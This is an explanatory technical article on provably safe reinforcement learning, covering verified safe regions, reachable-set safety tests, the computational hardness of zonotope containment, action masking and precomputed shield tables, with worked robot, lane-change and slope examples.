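# Computing the set of safe actions during reinforcement learning inside a verified safe region

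## The verified safe region and the safe actions in each state

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the learner, by trial and error. The learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that picks an action in each state, to collect more reward. Provably safe reinforcement learning also requires a mathematical proof, before each action is taken, that the action cannot lead to some specified harm. This requirement applies from the first trial, when the learner has no experience of its task.

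*Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) introduces the basics with a small version of Pac-Man. The actions are up, down, left, right and continue. Collecting the food earns 100 points, every other step loses 1 point, and the safety requirement is to avoid the ghost. An untrained network has no information about which moves lead to the food, so the learner has to explore by trying moves. Learning algorithms mix exploration with exploitation, which means taking the actions that have earned the most reward so far. In many algorithms, the policy gives a probability for each action (or a probability density for a continuous action such as a motor torque), and the learner samples an action from it. Early in training, the sampled actions are close to random, and some of them run into the ghost.

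### Safety while the learner is still learning

Because a finished policy is a fixed function, engineers can test it or try to prove properties of it before it controls anything important. During training, the policy changes with every update, and the algorithm deliberately tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A proof about the final policy cannot prevent earlier versions from reaching unsafe states.

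Most safe reinforcement learning methods discourage unsafe behavior, with a penalty in the reward or a limit on some measured cost. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call these soft constraints and note that such learners can be unsafe during training, especially at the start. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, add that even the trained policy has no formal guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues also trained five standard algorithm configurations without any protection, with ten random seeds each, on two small, well-understood tasks, an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. The learners were still breaking the safety limits after their training had converged.

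Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* for restricting training even in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, because an unrestricted learner may settle on a policy that relies on unsafe states or actions. If engineers add a safeguard after training, it blocks the actions the policy depends on, and the policy has never learned an alternative. This argument concerns the policy's performance and is separate from the argument about preventing harm during training.

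Dalrymple (2024) listed "probabilistic shielding" among possible training methods in *Safeguarded AI*, version 1.1 of the thesis behind an AI safety funding programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Once a verifier exists, training can use it so that actions it would reject are "not even considered in rollouts", the runs of experience from which a policy learns. Dalrymple said this would make training more efficient. The programme aimed to bound the probability of harm, which is a weaker guarantee than the "never" in the definitions below.

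Version 2.0, of May 2026, omits the proposal. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the programme cancelled its machine-learning area, which included the proposal, and moved the area's £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the area was meant to develop would probably arrive without a dedicated team. This reasoning concerns where funding helps and is not evidence against the technical idea. Version 2.0 still mentions control systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, but not shielded training. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's newest grants give £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects.

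### The region, the reachable set and the test

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A robot stands on a flat floor at position s = (s1, s2). At each step it chooses a displacement a, and a disturbance w, which nobody controls, pushes it a little further:

s' = s + a + w

Each component of a lies between −1 and 1, and each component of w between −0.1 and 0.1. The robot must stay in the triangle defined by s1 ≥ 0, s2 ≥ 0 and s1 + s2 ≤ 10, which has corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10).

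Write A for the set of all actions, W for the set of all disturbances that the model allows, and f(s, a, w) for the next state according to the model. The reachable set contains every state in which the system may be after an action:

Reach(s, a) = { f(s, a, w) : w ∈ W }

From s = (5, 4.5), the action a = (0.1, 0.1) has the target (5.1, 4.6). The reachable set is the square around that point, from 5.0 to 5.2 in the first coordinate and from 4.5 to 4.7 in the second.

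A safe region R is a set of states such that for every s in R, some action a in A satisfies Reach(s, a) ⊆ R. Control theorists call it a robust control invariant set. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes the basic version as a set in which there is always some action that keeps the trajectory inside. "Robust" means that the action must do this under every disturbance in W.

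R should exclude states in which the agent can no longer guarantee safety, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article, gives the example of a delivery drone flying over a grid of cells in a wind from the south-west. In one cell the drone has hit nothing, but the wind may carry it into a building whether it flies north or east. The article classes such states as dangerous. The states that remain after removing all of them form what game theorists call the winning region, which is where the agent should stay.

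The robot's triangle needs no trimming because it is already invariant. At the corner (0, 0) the robot can take (0.1, 0.1), at (10, 0) it can take (−0.3, 0.1), and at (0, 10) it can take (0.1, −0.3). Without a push, these actions would move it to (0.1, 0.1), (9.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 9.7), the corners of a slightly smaller triangle. No allowed push can move the robot from the small triangle to a point outside the big one. Any other point of the big triangle is a weighted average of its three corners. Averaging the three actions with the same weights gives an action that would move the robot to the matching point of the small triangle, and no component of that action exceeds 0.3 in size. Finding R is hard for realistic systems, and Yun and colleagues note that constructing such sets explicitly scales poorly with the number of state dimensions. This work is done before training starts, so R is assumed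 to be available from here on.

Given R, the safe action set in state s is

Safe(s) = { a ∈ A : Reach(s, a) ⊆ R }

The set of safe actions depends on R. If R is smaller than it could have been, some harmless actions count as unsafe because they lead out of R.

The safety test is a procedure φ that takes a state and an action and returns φ(s, a) = 1 for "verified safe" or 0 for "not verified". It may return 0 for a safe action, but it may return 1 only if Reach(s, a) lies inside R. At s = (5, 4.5), the two walls are far away and only the slanted edge matters. With a = (0.1, 0.1), the coordinates sum to 9.7 before the disturbance, and the worst push adds 0.2 to make 9.9, so the action passes. With a = (0.2, 0.2), the worst case is 9.9 + 0.2 = 10.1, so the action fails, even though the robot was aiming at a point inside the triangle and would usually have stayed there. If the pushes were spread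 evenly over W, it would leave about one time in eight.

The other kind of error, failing an action that is in fact safe, is allowed. Write Verified(s) for the actions with φ(s, a) = 1. Then

Verified(s) ⊆ Safe(s) ⊆ A

The first two sets differ because a test often uses an enclosure of the reachable set, which is larger than the reachable set itself but easier to compute. Suppose the robot's test rounded every disturbance range up to ±0.2. At (5, 4.5), it would compute 9.7 + 0.4 = 10.1 for the action (0.1, 0.1) and reject it, although the action is safe.

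### Why the learner stays inside

Let s(t) be the state at step t. Suppose s(0) is in R, the learner takes only verified actions, and the real next state is always in the model's reachable set. Then s(t) is in R for every t.

The proof is by induction. The claim holds at t = 0 by assumption. If it holds at step t, the learner takes some action a(t) with φ(s(t), a(t)) = 1, so Reach(s(t), a(t)) ⊆ R. The real next state s(t+1) is in that reachable set, so it is in R and the claim holds at t + 1.

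The learner must always have a verified action to take. Invariance guarantees that a safe action exists, but a crude test may fail to verify any. If the robot's test rounded the disturbance up to ±0.4, no action at the corner (10, 0) would pass. The robot needs a2 ≥ 0.4 to clear the lower wall, and its strongest move to the left is a1 = −1, so the coordinates sum to at least 9.4. The assumed disturbance can add 0.8, which brings the sum to 10.2, above the limit of 10. Krasowski and colleagues rule this problem out by counting an action as verified only if every state it may lead to also has a verified action, and by requiring the learner to start in a state that has one.

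The argument does not depend on the policy, so its conclusion holds even if the network is untrained, badly trained or in the middle of an update. This makes the method suitable for use during training, and it is also why the restriction must apply to the actions.

What invariance buys is easiest to see from the question it replaces. Without R, asking whether an action is safe means asking whether, after it and whatever disturbance follows, there is a next action such that, whatever disturbance follows that one, there is another, and so on without end:

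∃a(0) ∀w(0) ∃a(1) ∀w(1) ∃a(2) ∀w(2) …

No program can check an infinite chain like this term by term. Computing R in advance makes this unnecessary, because the chain can always continue from any state in R. During training, the program only has to check whether the action leads to a state in R under every w in W.

Some methods precompute a smaller set but need a longer test. Krasowski and colleagues describe predicting the reachable sets several steps ahead, under a planned sequence of actions, and checking that the last one lies in a known safe terminal set. Yun and colleagues simulate a backup policy forward from the current state and require it to reach a small certified set within a fixed time. The states from which the policy succeeds form an invariant region, which does not need to be described explicitly.

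### What the model has to cover

The weak point of the proof is the assumption that the real next state lies in the model's reachable set. If the real pushes on the robot can reach 0.2, then the action (0.1, 0.1) at (5, 4.5), which passed the test, can take the robot to a coordinate sum of 10.1, outside the triangle. The induction is still valid for the modeled robot, but it doesn't guarantee that the real robot stays in the triangle.

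Krasowski and colleagues call a model conformant if it covers both the randomness of the real system and the modeller's ignorance about it, in everything that matters for safety. A simple model with a large enough W is sufficient. Engineers can check the model against recordings of the real system, but this only covers recorded behaviour. A larger W also leaves fewer safe actions in each state, and with pushes of ±0.4 the triangle is no longer invariant. Without a conformant model, safety in this sense cannot be proved.

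In the quadrotor experiments, the learners restricted to verified actions never broke the limits. This is reassuring about the software, but the simulated disturbances came from a bounded set chosen in advance to satisfy the proof's assumption. The result therefore confirms the proof only under that assumption and provides no evidence about safety in real wind.

Sometimes no safe region exists because the agent cannot avoid harm in the worst case. For example, a drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests accepting a small probability of harm over a limited number of steps in such cases. In driving, engineers often weaken the safety requirement instead, so that a collision does not count as a violation if another road user made it unavoidable.

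The model can also differ from reality in how it treats time. The test checks safety only when the learner acts, but a physical system keeps moving between actions. For the continuous systems that Yun and colleagues study, safety at the moments of action extends to the time between them only if the dynamics are regular enough and the controller acts often enough.

### Intervals, polytopes and zonotopes

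The form in which a computer stores R, W and the reachable sets determines which questions about them it can answer quickly. Three forms are common.

The simplest representation is an interval for each coordinate, which gives a box. W, for example, is the box [−0.1, 0.1] × [−0.1, 0.1]. Describing a box takes two numbers per dimension, and checking whether a point is inside takes two comparisons per dimension. But boxes approximate slanted edges poorly. The largest box that fits into the robot's triangle is [0, 5] × [0, 5], which covers only half the triangle's area.

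A polytope is a flat-sided convex set, and a list of linear inequalities Cx ≤ q can describe it, with one row of the matrix C for each side. The triangle is a polytope with three rows:

−s1 ≤ 0, −s2 ≤ 0, s1 + s2 ≤ 10

A zonotope is a special kind of polytope that is symmetric about a centre c. One stores the centre and a list of vectors, called generators, instead of the sides. The generators form the columns of a matrix G, and the zonotope is the set of points c + Gβ where each entry of β lies between −1 and 1. For example, the centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (1, 1) give a parallelogram with corners (2, 1), (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, −1). Adding a third generator, (0, 1), would make it a hexagon. Every box is a zonotope whose generators point along the axes, but the robot's triangle is not a zonotope, because it has no centre of symmetry.

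Zonotopes are popular for reachable sets because the arithmetic is easy. Applying a linear map to a zonotope means applying it to the centre and to each generator. Adding two zonotopes (every point of one plus every point of the other) means adding their centres and joining their lists of generators, as Walter and colleagues explain for both operations. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends zonotopes for large systems for similar reasons. The robot's reachable set is the zonotope with centre s + a and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1).

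The robot's test then asks whether a zonotope lies inside a polytope, and there is a short formula for that. Take one side of the polytope, v·x ≤ q. Over the zonotope, v·x is largest when each entry of β is 1 or −1, whichever makes its generator's contribution positive. The maximum is v·c plus the sum of the absolute values |v·g| over all generators g, and the zonotope respects that side exactly when this number is at most q. Doing it for all sides at once gives the test that Krasowski and colleagues use:

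Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

where the bars take absolute values entry by entry and 1 is a column of ones. For the robot at (5, 4.5) with a = (0.1, 0.1), the left side is (−5.0, −4.5, 9.9) and the right side is (0, 0, 10), so all three rows hold. With a = (0.2, 0.2) the third entry becomes 10.1.

The robot's motion is linear, so its reachable set is exactly a zonotope. For nonlinear systems, Walter and colleagues replace the dynamics near the current state with a linear formula plus a noise zonotope large enough to contain the error. The test keeps the same form, but the extra noise makes the enclosure bigger than the true reachable set, so some safe actions near the edge of R will fail the test.

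## Why testing one action is easier than describing all safe ones

A learner restricted to verified actions needs a way to find them. The safety test checks one action at a time. This is quick, but the usual view in the field is that it is not enough, because training needs all the safe actions in the current state at every step, and working them out is slow. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), a paper on restricting continuous actions during training, calls obtaining this set a major challenge in practice, especially when it differs from state to state.

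This view assumes that testing one action takes little computation, that describing the whole safe action set takes a lot, and that the learner needs the whole set. Each assumption holds for some systems but not others.

### When a single test is cheap

The robot's test, Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q, mostly consists of one matrix multiplication. For a system with 12 state variables, a safe region with 100 sides and a reachable set with 50 generators, computing CG requires 60,000 multiplications, which takes well under a millisecond. The test is this fast because it can check each side of the region separately. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* that this method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

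The recipe requires a list of the region's sides, which can be enormous for large systems. In *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) computed safe regions for a platoon of vehicles driving in a line. Each region was a zonotope with two dimensions and five generators per vehicle, so a region for ten vehicles takes only 1,020 numbers to store. But a zonotope with m generators in n dimensions can have up to 2·C(m, n−1) sides, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. That is up to 240 sides for two vehicles, 155,040 for four and about 61 trillion for ten.

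A program can avoid the list if it only has to check a single point. It can show that a point p lies in a zonotope by finding one allowed β with c + Gβ = p. Kulmburg and Althoff, in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, find such a β with one linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers can solve in polynomial time. In the platoon experiments, a controller that solves such a linear program at each step took 3.6 milliseconds per step for two vehicles and 5.9 for ten.

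With disturbances, however, the reachable set contains more than one point, and each point needs its own β. Because the region is convex, it is enough to check the corners of the reachable set. But a reachable set with m generators can have up to 2^m corners, so adding one generator can double the work.

### When an exact test is hard

Kulmburg and Althoff proved that deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. Zonotope containment is in co-NP because a single point of the first zonotope that lies outside the second proves a "no" answer, and one linear program can confirm that the point is outside. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem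 in NP. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

An unsafe action has a short proof that it is unsafe. Verifying an action as safe, however, requires a proof that its reachable set fits inside the safe region, and in the worst case nobody knows a short proof of that.

The difficulty also shows up in running times. Kulmburg and Althoff timed their methods on a laptop processor, using random zonotopes with twice as many generators as dimensions. Checking every corner took up to 120 seconds in six dimensions. Converting the outer zonotope into inequalities failed above ten dimensions, where it would have needed about 800 GB of memory.

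*Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, by Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, presents a later exact method that is much faster. It builds each corner one generator at a time, starting with the longest. If the remaining generators are too short to reach the boundary of the outer set, the program skips every corner that begins this way. In five dimensions with ten generators, the search took 0.47 seconds on average. It took 0.84 seconds for a simulated quadrotor whose reachable set had 600 generators, and so up to 2^600 sign combinations. With one 0.47-second check per step, a million training steps would need more than five days of checking.

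#### Hardness in the number of dimensions

Checking containment takes only polynomial time when the number of dimensions is fixed, because a program can list and check every corner of the zonotope. A zonotope with m generators in d dimensions has on the order of m^(d−1) corners. For 100 generators, this expression gives 10,000 in three dimensions and 10 billion in six.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no exact algorithm for this problem can remove the dimension d from the exponent of m, for example by running in time 2^d times a fixed power of m. The hypothesis, which is unproved, is roughly that deciding whether a logical formula can be made true takes time exponential in its number of variables. If it holds, listing the corners is essentially the best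 possible exact method. Here d is the dimension of the state space, which contains both zonotopes, not the number of action components.

#### Approximate answers

An algorithm could instead estimate the factor by which R must be scaled for the reachable set to just fit inside it. If the factor is 1 or less, the set already fits. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a fixed multiple of the true factor, however large that multiple is. NP = RP would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

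They also explained why a popular shortcut works so well. The shortcut, from *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019), is a set of linear conditions that guarantee containment but are not always met when containment holds. For zonotopes with the same centre, the factor computed from these conditions is never below the true value and is at most √m times that value, where m is the number of generators of the inner zonotope. With 16 generators, it is at most four times the true value. In practice the factor is often exact, and it is always exact if the outer zonotope has as many generators as dimensions and the generators are linearly independent.

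Errors in this direction are acceptable for φ. The hardness results rule out a fast test that is exact for every pair of zonotopes, but not a fast test that is sometimes too cautious. The first premise therefore mostly holds even when R is a zonotope, although the verified action set is smaller.

#### Neural networks as models

Engineers sometimes train a neural network on recorded data and use it as the model f. To test an action, a program must then show that the network maps every disturbance in W to a state in R. (It must also allow for the difference between the network and the real system.)

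Many networks are built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Such a network is linear on each of many small pieces of its input space, and an exact program can check the pieces one by one. For a network with ℓ layers, at most n units per hidden layer and d inputs, the number of pieces is on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d). A test fixes the state and action, so d counts only the components of the disturbance. With two disturbance components and two hidden layers of 50 units, the formula gives 50^4, or 6.25 million pieces.

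Froese and colleagues proved that going through the pieces is also essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. If the number of layers can grow, verification remains hard even when only one input varies. As with zonotopes, faster methods enclose the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler set.

### What makes the whole set expensive

For the robot at (5, 4.5), describing all the safe actions is no harder than testing one. Leaving the action a unspecified in the test gives a1 + a2 ≤ 0.3, which together with the limits on the robot's strength is a complete description. The same is true of all linear systems with a region given by inequalities. In other systems, describing all the safe actions can be harder because of the number of actions, the shape of the set, the dependence on later actions or the need to repeat the work in each state.

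#### The number of actions

If there are only a few actions, as in Pac-Man, a program can test each one for safety. Krasowski and colleagues describe this as the typical way to build a mask for discrete actions.

A program can list the values of a continuous action only after dividing each component into levels. With 21 levels per component (−1, −0.9 and so on up to 1), there are 441 actions in two dimensions and 85,766,121 in six. At one microsecond per test, testing the six-dimensional grid takes 86 seconds in each state, so a run of a million steps would take about 2.7 years. The tests are independent, so a graphics processor can run many at once, but each additional action component multiplies the work by 21.

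#### Curved, holed and disconnected sets

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2023) points out that the safe action set is often hard to compute for continuous actions because it has a complicated non-convex shape. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) Obstacles are a common cause. A state inside a polytope, such as the robot's triangle, must satisfy all of the polytope's inequalities, but a state outside a polytope-shaped obstacle only has to be beyond one of its sides. The safe actions are then a union of pieces, one for each side. With several obstacles, an action has to clear all of them, and it can clear each one on any side. Ten four-sided obstacles therefore give 4^10 combinations of sides, more than a million.

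Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate their method with a small nonlinear system. It has two action components, with u1 between −1 and 0 and u2 between 0 and 2. If the disturbance is left out, solving their equations gives the position after one second:

x1 = 4 + 1.7u1 + u1²u2

x2 = 1.7 + u1u2

The obstacle is the set of positions where 4x1 + x2 ≥ 14 and x1 + 4x2 ≥ 8. The action (−0.58, 0) is safe because it makes 4x1 + x2 equal 13.76, which is below 14. The action (−0.58, 1) is safe because it makes x1 + 4x2 equal 7.83, which is below 8. The action halfway between them, (−0.58, 0.5), gives 14.14 and 8.82, so the system ends up inside the obstacle. The set of safe actions has a notch with curved edges, and no list of linear inequalities describes it exactly, but testing any one action only requires putting two numbers into the formulas.

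The set of safe actions can also consist of separate pieces. Suppose a car is approaching a parked van and can shift sideways by up to 2 metres in either direction before reaching it. If the van blocks every shift of less than 1.1 metres, the safe shifts are those from −2 to −1.1 metres and those from 1.1 to 2 metres. The car can pass on either side, but averaging a safe left shift and a safe right shift may take it into the van. A drone facing a balloon, however, can pass above, below or on either side, so its safe actions form a single piece with a hole in the middle.

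Disconnected sets of safe actions are awkward for learning because many policies draw their actions from a single bell curve. Theile, Bernardini and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* that drawing again after a rejected action may not help if the curve is too narrow or poorly aligned with the safe actions. For example, a narrow curve centred on the van would keep producing rejected actions.

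#### Safety that depends on later actions

Some methods precompute only a small safe set and look several steps ahead. To verify one action, a program only needs to find one sequence of later actions that leads into that set, but describing all the safe first actions requires eliminating the later actions from the safety conditions.

Consider a cart on a rail at position 2.5. It moves by a0 now and by a1 next, each between −1 and 1, and must then be between 4 and 5. The choice a0 = 0.6 is safe because a1 = 1 would bring the cart to 4.1. Describing every safe a0 requires removing a1 from these conditions:

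4 ≤ 2.5 + a0 + a1 ≤ 5

−1 ≤ a1 ≤ 1

The textbook method pairs each lower bound on a1 with each upper bound. The lower bounds are 1.5 − a0 and −1, and the upper bounds are 2.5 − a0 and 1. A suitable a1 exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound. Only 1.5 − a0 ≤ 1 restricts the cart, so a0 must be at least 0.5.

The number of pairs grows quickly in larger problems. Eliminating a variable with ten lower and ten upper bounds gives 100 inequalities. If the inequalities split evenly between lower and upper bounds at each later step, there are 2,500 after the second elimination and 1,562,500 after the third. Many are redundant, but identifying them takes further work. A ten-step plan with two components per action has 18 later numbers to eliminate. Disturbances complicate this further, because a later action may depend on earlier disturbances.

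Leaving the later actions in the description avoids having to eliminate them, but makes the set harder to work with. Sadraddini and Tedrake cite Kellner's proof that checking whether one polytope contains another is also hard when the polytopes are described as projections of higher-dimensional ones.

#### Starting again in each state

At (2, 2), the robot is far from every wall and all its actions are safe. At (0, 0), both components of the action must be at least 0.1, and at (5, 4.5) they may add up to at most 0.3. In a continuous state space, a learner hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so storing old descriptions of the safe actions does not help without proof that they also apply to nearby states.

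*Excluding the Irrelevant* gives the example of a rule against sharp steering at high speed, which engineers could work out in advance, but safe sets usually depend much more closely on the state. According to the paper, computing a tight set may take more time than the learner saves by needing fewer training samples, but this is often acceptable if the set comes with a safety guarantee.

### Why testing many points does not fill the gaps

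Testing a fine grid of actions does not prove that the actions between the safe ones are also safe. Suppose a thin post replaces the van, and the car is a point that the wind can push sideways by up to 0.01 metres. If the post occupies sideways positions from 0.04 to 0.06, any shift from 0.03 to 0.07 may hit it. A program that tests shifts at intervals of 0.1 finds that 0 and 0.1 are safe and misses the post. Halving the spacing would reveal this post, but a thinner one could still fit between the new points, and the same is true however many actions the program tests.

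Proving something about the gaps between tested actions takes more knowledge of the system. One can, for example, test a whole block of actions at once. Suppose the robot is at (5, 4.5) and the block contains all actions with both components between −0.15 and 0.15. The coordinates start at a sum of 9.5, the action adds at most 0.3 and the disturbance adds at most 0.2, so the sum can reach exactly 10, which is within the limit. This one calculation proves infinitely many actions safe. If R is a zonotope instead of a list of inequalities, the calculation becomes a containment problem with extra generators for the actions, and the hardness results apply to it.

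A program can also use the margin by which an action passes the test. If there is a known limit on how quickly the next state can change as the action changes, an action that passes by a wide enough margin shows that nearby actions are safe too. If the safe action set is known to be convex, every weighted average of tested safe actions is also safe, so a few tests can cover a large area.

Even for convex sets, yes/no answers about points can establish only a limited amount. Eisenbrand and colleagues study the general problem, in which the inner set is a known zonotope and the outer set is convex but known only through a procedure that reports whether a given point is inside it. Their algorithm draws a random direction and uses it to choose a point of the zonotope. It then shortens the generators that align closely with that direction, changes coordinates and repeats. After many such runs,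 it checks whether each chosen point is in the outer set.

If any checked point lies outside the outer set, the zonotope does not fit. Otherwise, the algorithm reports that the zonotope fits into a copy of the outer set enlarged by a factor proportional to √(d/log d), where d is the dimension. Up to a constant, no algorithm that checks only polynomially many points can guarantee a smaller factor. Eisenbrand and colleagues proved this limit for every full-dimensional zonotope, extending an earlier result for cubes. They know of no polynomial-time algorithm with a better general factor, even when both sets are explicitly given zonotopes.

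Using this result for safety would require first enlarging the zonotope by the same factor, which makes the test very cautious in high dimensions. A report that the zonotope fits would still have a small chance of being wrong. The user can make that chance as small as desired, but the definition of a verified action does not allow any chance of error.

The sampling methods of Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff have the same limitation. They can disprove containment with certainty but confirm it only with some probability, and the guaranteed probability falls quickly as dimensions are added. If 10,000 random samples reach at most halfway from the centre of the outer set to its boundary, their formula guarantees that the inner set fits with a probability of at least 96% in five dimensions, 47% in six and 0.004% in twelve. The methods were more accurate than this in experiments, so the formula is probably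 too pessimistic, but the higher accuracy has not been proved.

### What hardness means for two to six action components

Worst-case hardness describes how the computation needed for the hardest examples grows with the size of the problem. The problem may still be easy for a particular robot with two or even six action components. Kulmburg and Althoff's random examples, for instance, included large groups on which the linear shortcut was always right.

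Having few action components does not make the exact test easy either, because its difficulty depends on the state space and the reachable set. The quadrotor with 600 generators, for example, has 12 state variables but only three control inputs. Having few disturbance components helps more. If a linear system has two disturbance components, its reachable set after one step has at most four corners, so four linear programs give an exact answer even if R is a zonotope with many generators.

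The number of action components affects the difficulty of describing all safe actions more than that of testing one. A zonotope of safe actions with 20 generators can have up to 40 sides in two dimensions and up to 31,008 in six. With two components, it is often practical to compute a fine grid or an exact outline in each state. With six, a grid is usually impractical, and whether an exact outline is practical depends on the structure of the system.

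The containment theorems concern the difficulty of testing one action or a block of actions, so they don't directly prove the second premise. The counts and examples above support that premise, most strongly for nonlinear systems with obstacles and several action components. Under their assumptions, the theorems do rule out a general method that is both exact and fast for every zonotope region. Practical methods therefore have to use special structure, run for a long time or leave out some safe actions.

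### Whether the learner needs the whole set

The third premise is about learning, so no theorem on containment can settle it. Krasowski and colleagues state a weaker version for action masking. They say that if a program can efficiently verify only one or a few actions in each state, the learner cannot learn properly because it cannot try different actions and find the best. They require only a "sufficiently large" set of verified actions, though they consider the full safe action set ideal. Their requirement also applies only to masking, because action projection and action replacement need just one safe action whenever the policy proposes an unverified one.

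## Finite action lists and tables computed in advance

Once a program has tested every action on a short list, it can build the mask by setting the probability of the failures to zero. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The masked policy is

π′(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, b) π(b | s)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Since φ is 1 or 0, the numerator removes the failures, and the division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

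Suppose a car's policy assigns probability 0.5 to changing left, 0.3 to keeping its lane and 0.2 to changing right, and the left change fails the safety test. Its probability becomes 0, and the other two are divided by their sum, 0.5, to give 0.6 and 0.4. The learning algorithm must use these new probabilities in its updates because it drew its action from them.

If the policy puts all its probability on actions that fail the safety check, the formula divides by zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and, in that case, gives all safe actions equal probability. If no action passes the check, a backup controller must take over.

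### Lane changes in recorded traffic

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) trained learners with such a mask for highway driving. The learner chooses between changing left, changing right and continuing in its lane. It observes 16 continuous variables, mostly the distances and relative speeds of six surrounding vehicles. If the mask rules out all three actions, a cruise controller with its own safety proof takes over.

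To test an action, the program first computes every part of the road that each surrounding vehicle could occupy, given its physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing. It then generates possible trajectories for the learner's car and adds full braking to the end of each. The action passes if at least one trajectory never overlaps those parts of the road and ends in a state from which the car can remain safe.

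The traffic came from 5.1 hours of recordings on German highways. For each task, the researchers removed one vehicle and gave the learner its starting point and destination. The masked learners caused no collisions in training or testing. This count excludes collisions that other vehicles caused, since a recorded vehicle cannot react to the learner. Two masked learners with different network types reached their destination in 87.5% and 75.4% of test scenarios. Their unmasked counterparts reached it in 95.0% and 97.1%, but collided in 1.3% and 0.8%.

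Masked training needed one million steps instead of three million, but it took 16 times as long overall because an average step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112. Most of the extra time went into generating and checking trajectories for every action instead of only the chosen one. Even a short list of actions can take a long time to check if each test is slow.

When the researchers switched the mask off after training, the learners trained with it collided in 23% and 27% of scenarios. The mask has to stay on after training because these learners had never experienced dangerous situations and had not learned to handle them.

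The learners trained without a mask and given one only for testing reached their destination in 87% of scenarios, about as often as the better masked learner. This is evidence against the argument that a policy trained without restrictions will perform badly once engineers add a safeguard. But in the experiments that Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) report in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, restricting the learner during training worked better than restricting it afterwards. The difference may depend on how much the unrestricted policy relies on unsafe actions. On the highway, that policy rarely collided, so the mask probably had little to correct.

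### Computing the whole table backwards

If the system has finitely many states, a program can work out the safe actions for all of them before training and store them in a table. The learner then only has to look up its current state. This is the classic form of a shield. The computation also finds the safe region, so nobody has to supply R in advance:

1. Keep every state that meets the safety specification, with all its actions.
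2. Delete every state-action pair that can lead to a state outside the kept set.
3. Delete every state that has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Consider a robot on a slippery slope with five cells. Cell 5 is a ditch, which the robot must avoid. The model lists every cell to which each action may lead:

| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 or 4 | 4 |
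| 4 | 3 or 5 | 5 |

The program starts with cells 1 to 4 and eight state-action pairs. Both actions in cell 4 can lead to the ditch, so the program deletes both pairs and then cell 4. Both actions in cell 3 can then lead outside the kept set, "down" always and "up" if the robot slips, so the program deletes cell 3 too. In the next round, it deletes "down" in cell 2 because it leads to cell 3, but keeps "up". After that, nothing changes. The finished table allows both actions in cell 1 and only "up" in cell 2.

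Every remaining state-action pair leads only to remaining states, and every remaining state has an action, so the robot can stay within those states forever. The table is also the most permissive one possible, meaning that it contains every entry of every table that keeps the robot safe forever. To prove this, suppose the program deletes entries from one of these safe tables, and consider the first entry it deletes. If that entry is a state-action pair, it must be able to lead outside the states still kept. But it leads only to states in the safe table, and the program has not deleted any of those yet. If the entry is a state, it must have no actions left, but the program has not deleted any of its actions in the safe table. Both cases are contradictions, so the program never deletes an entry of a safe table.

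According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. A system with k yes/no variables has 2^k states, which is about a thousand for 10 variables and a billion for 30. With 100 levels per variable, four variables give 100 million states and six give a trillion. The best shielding methods handle models with billions of states, but according to the article, real applications will probably need far more.

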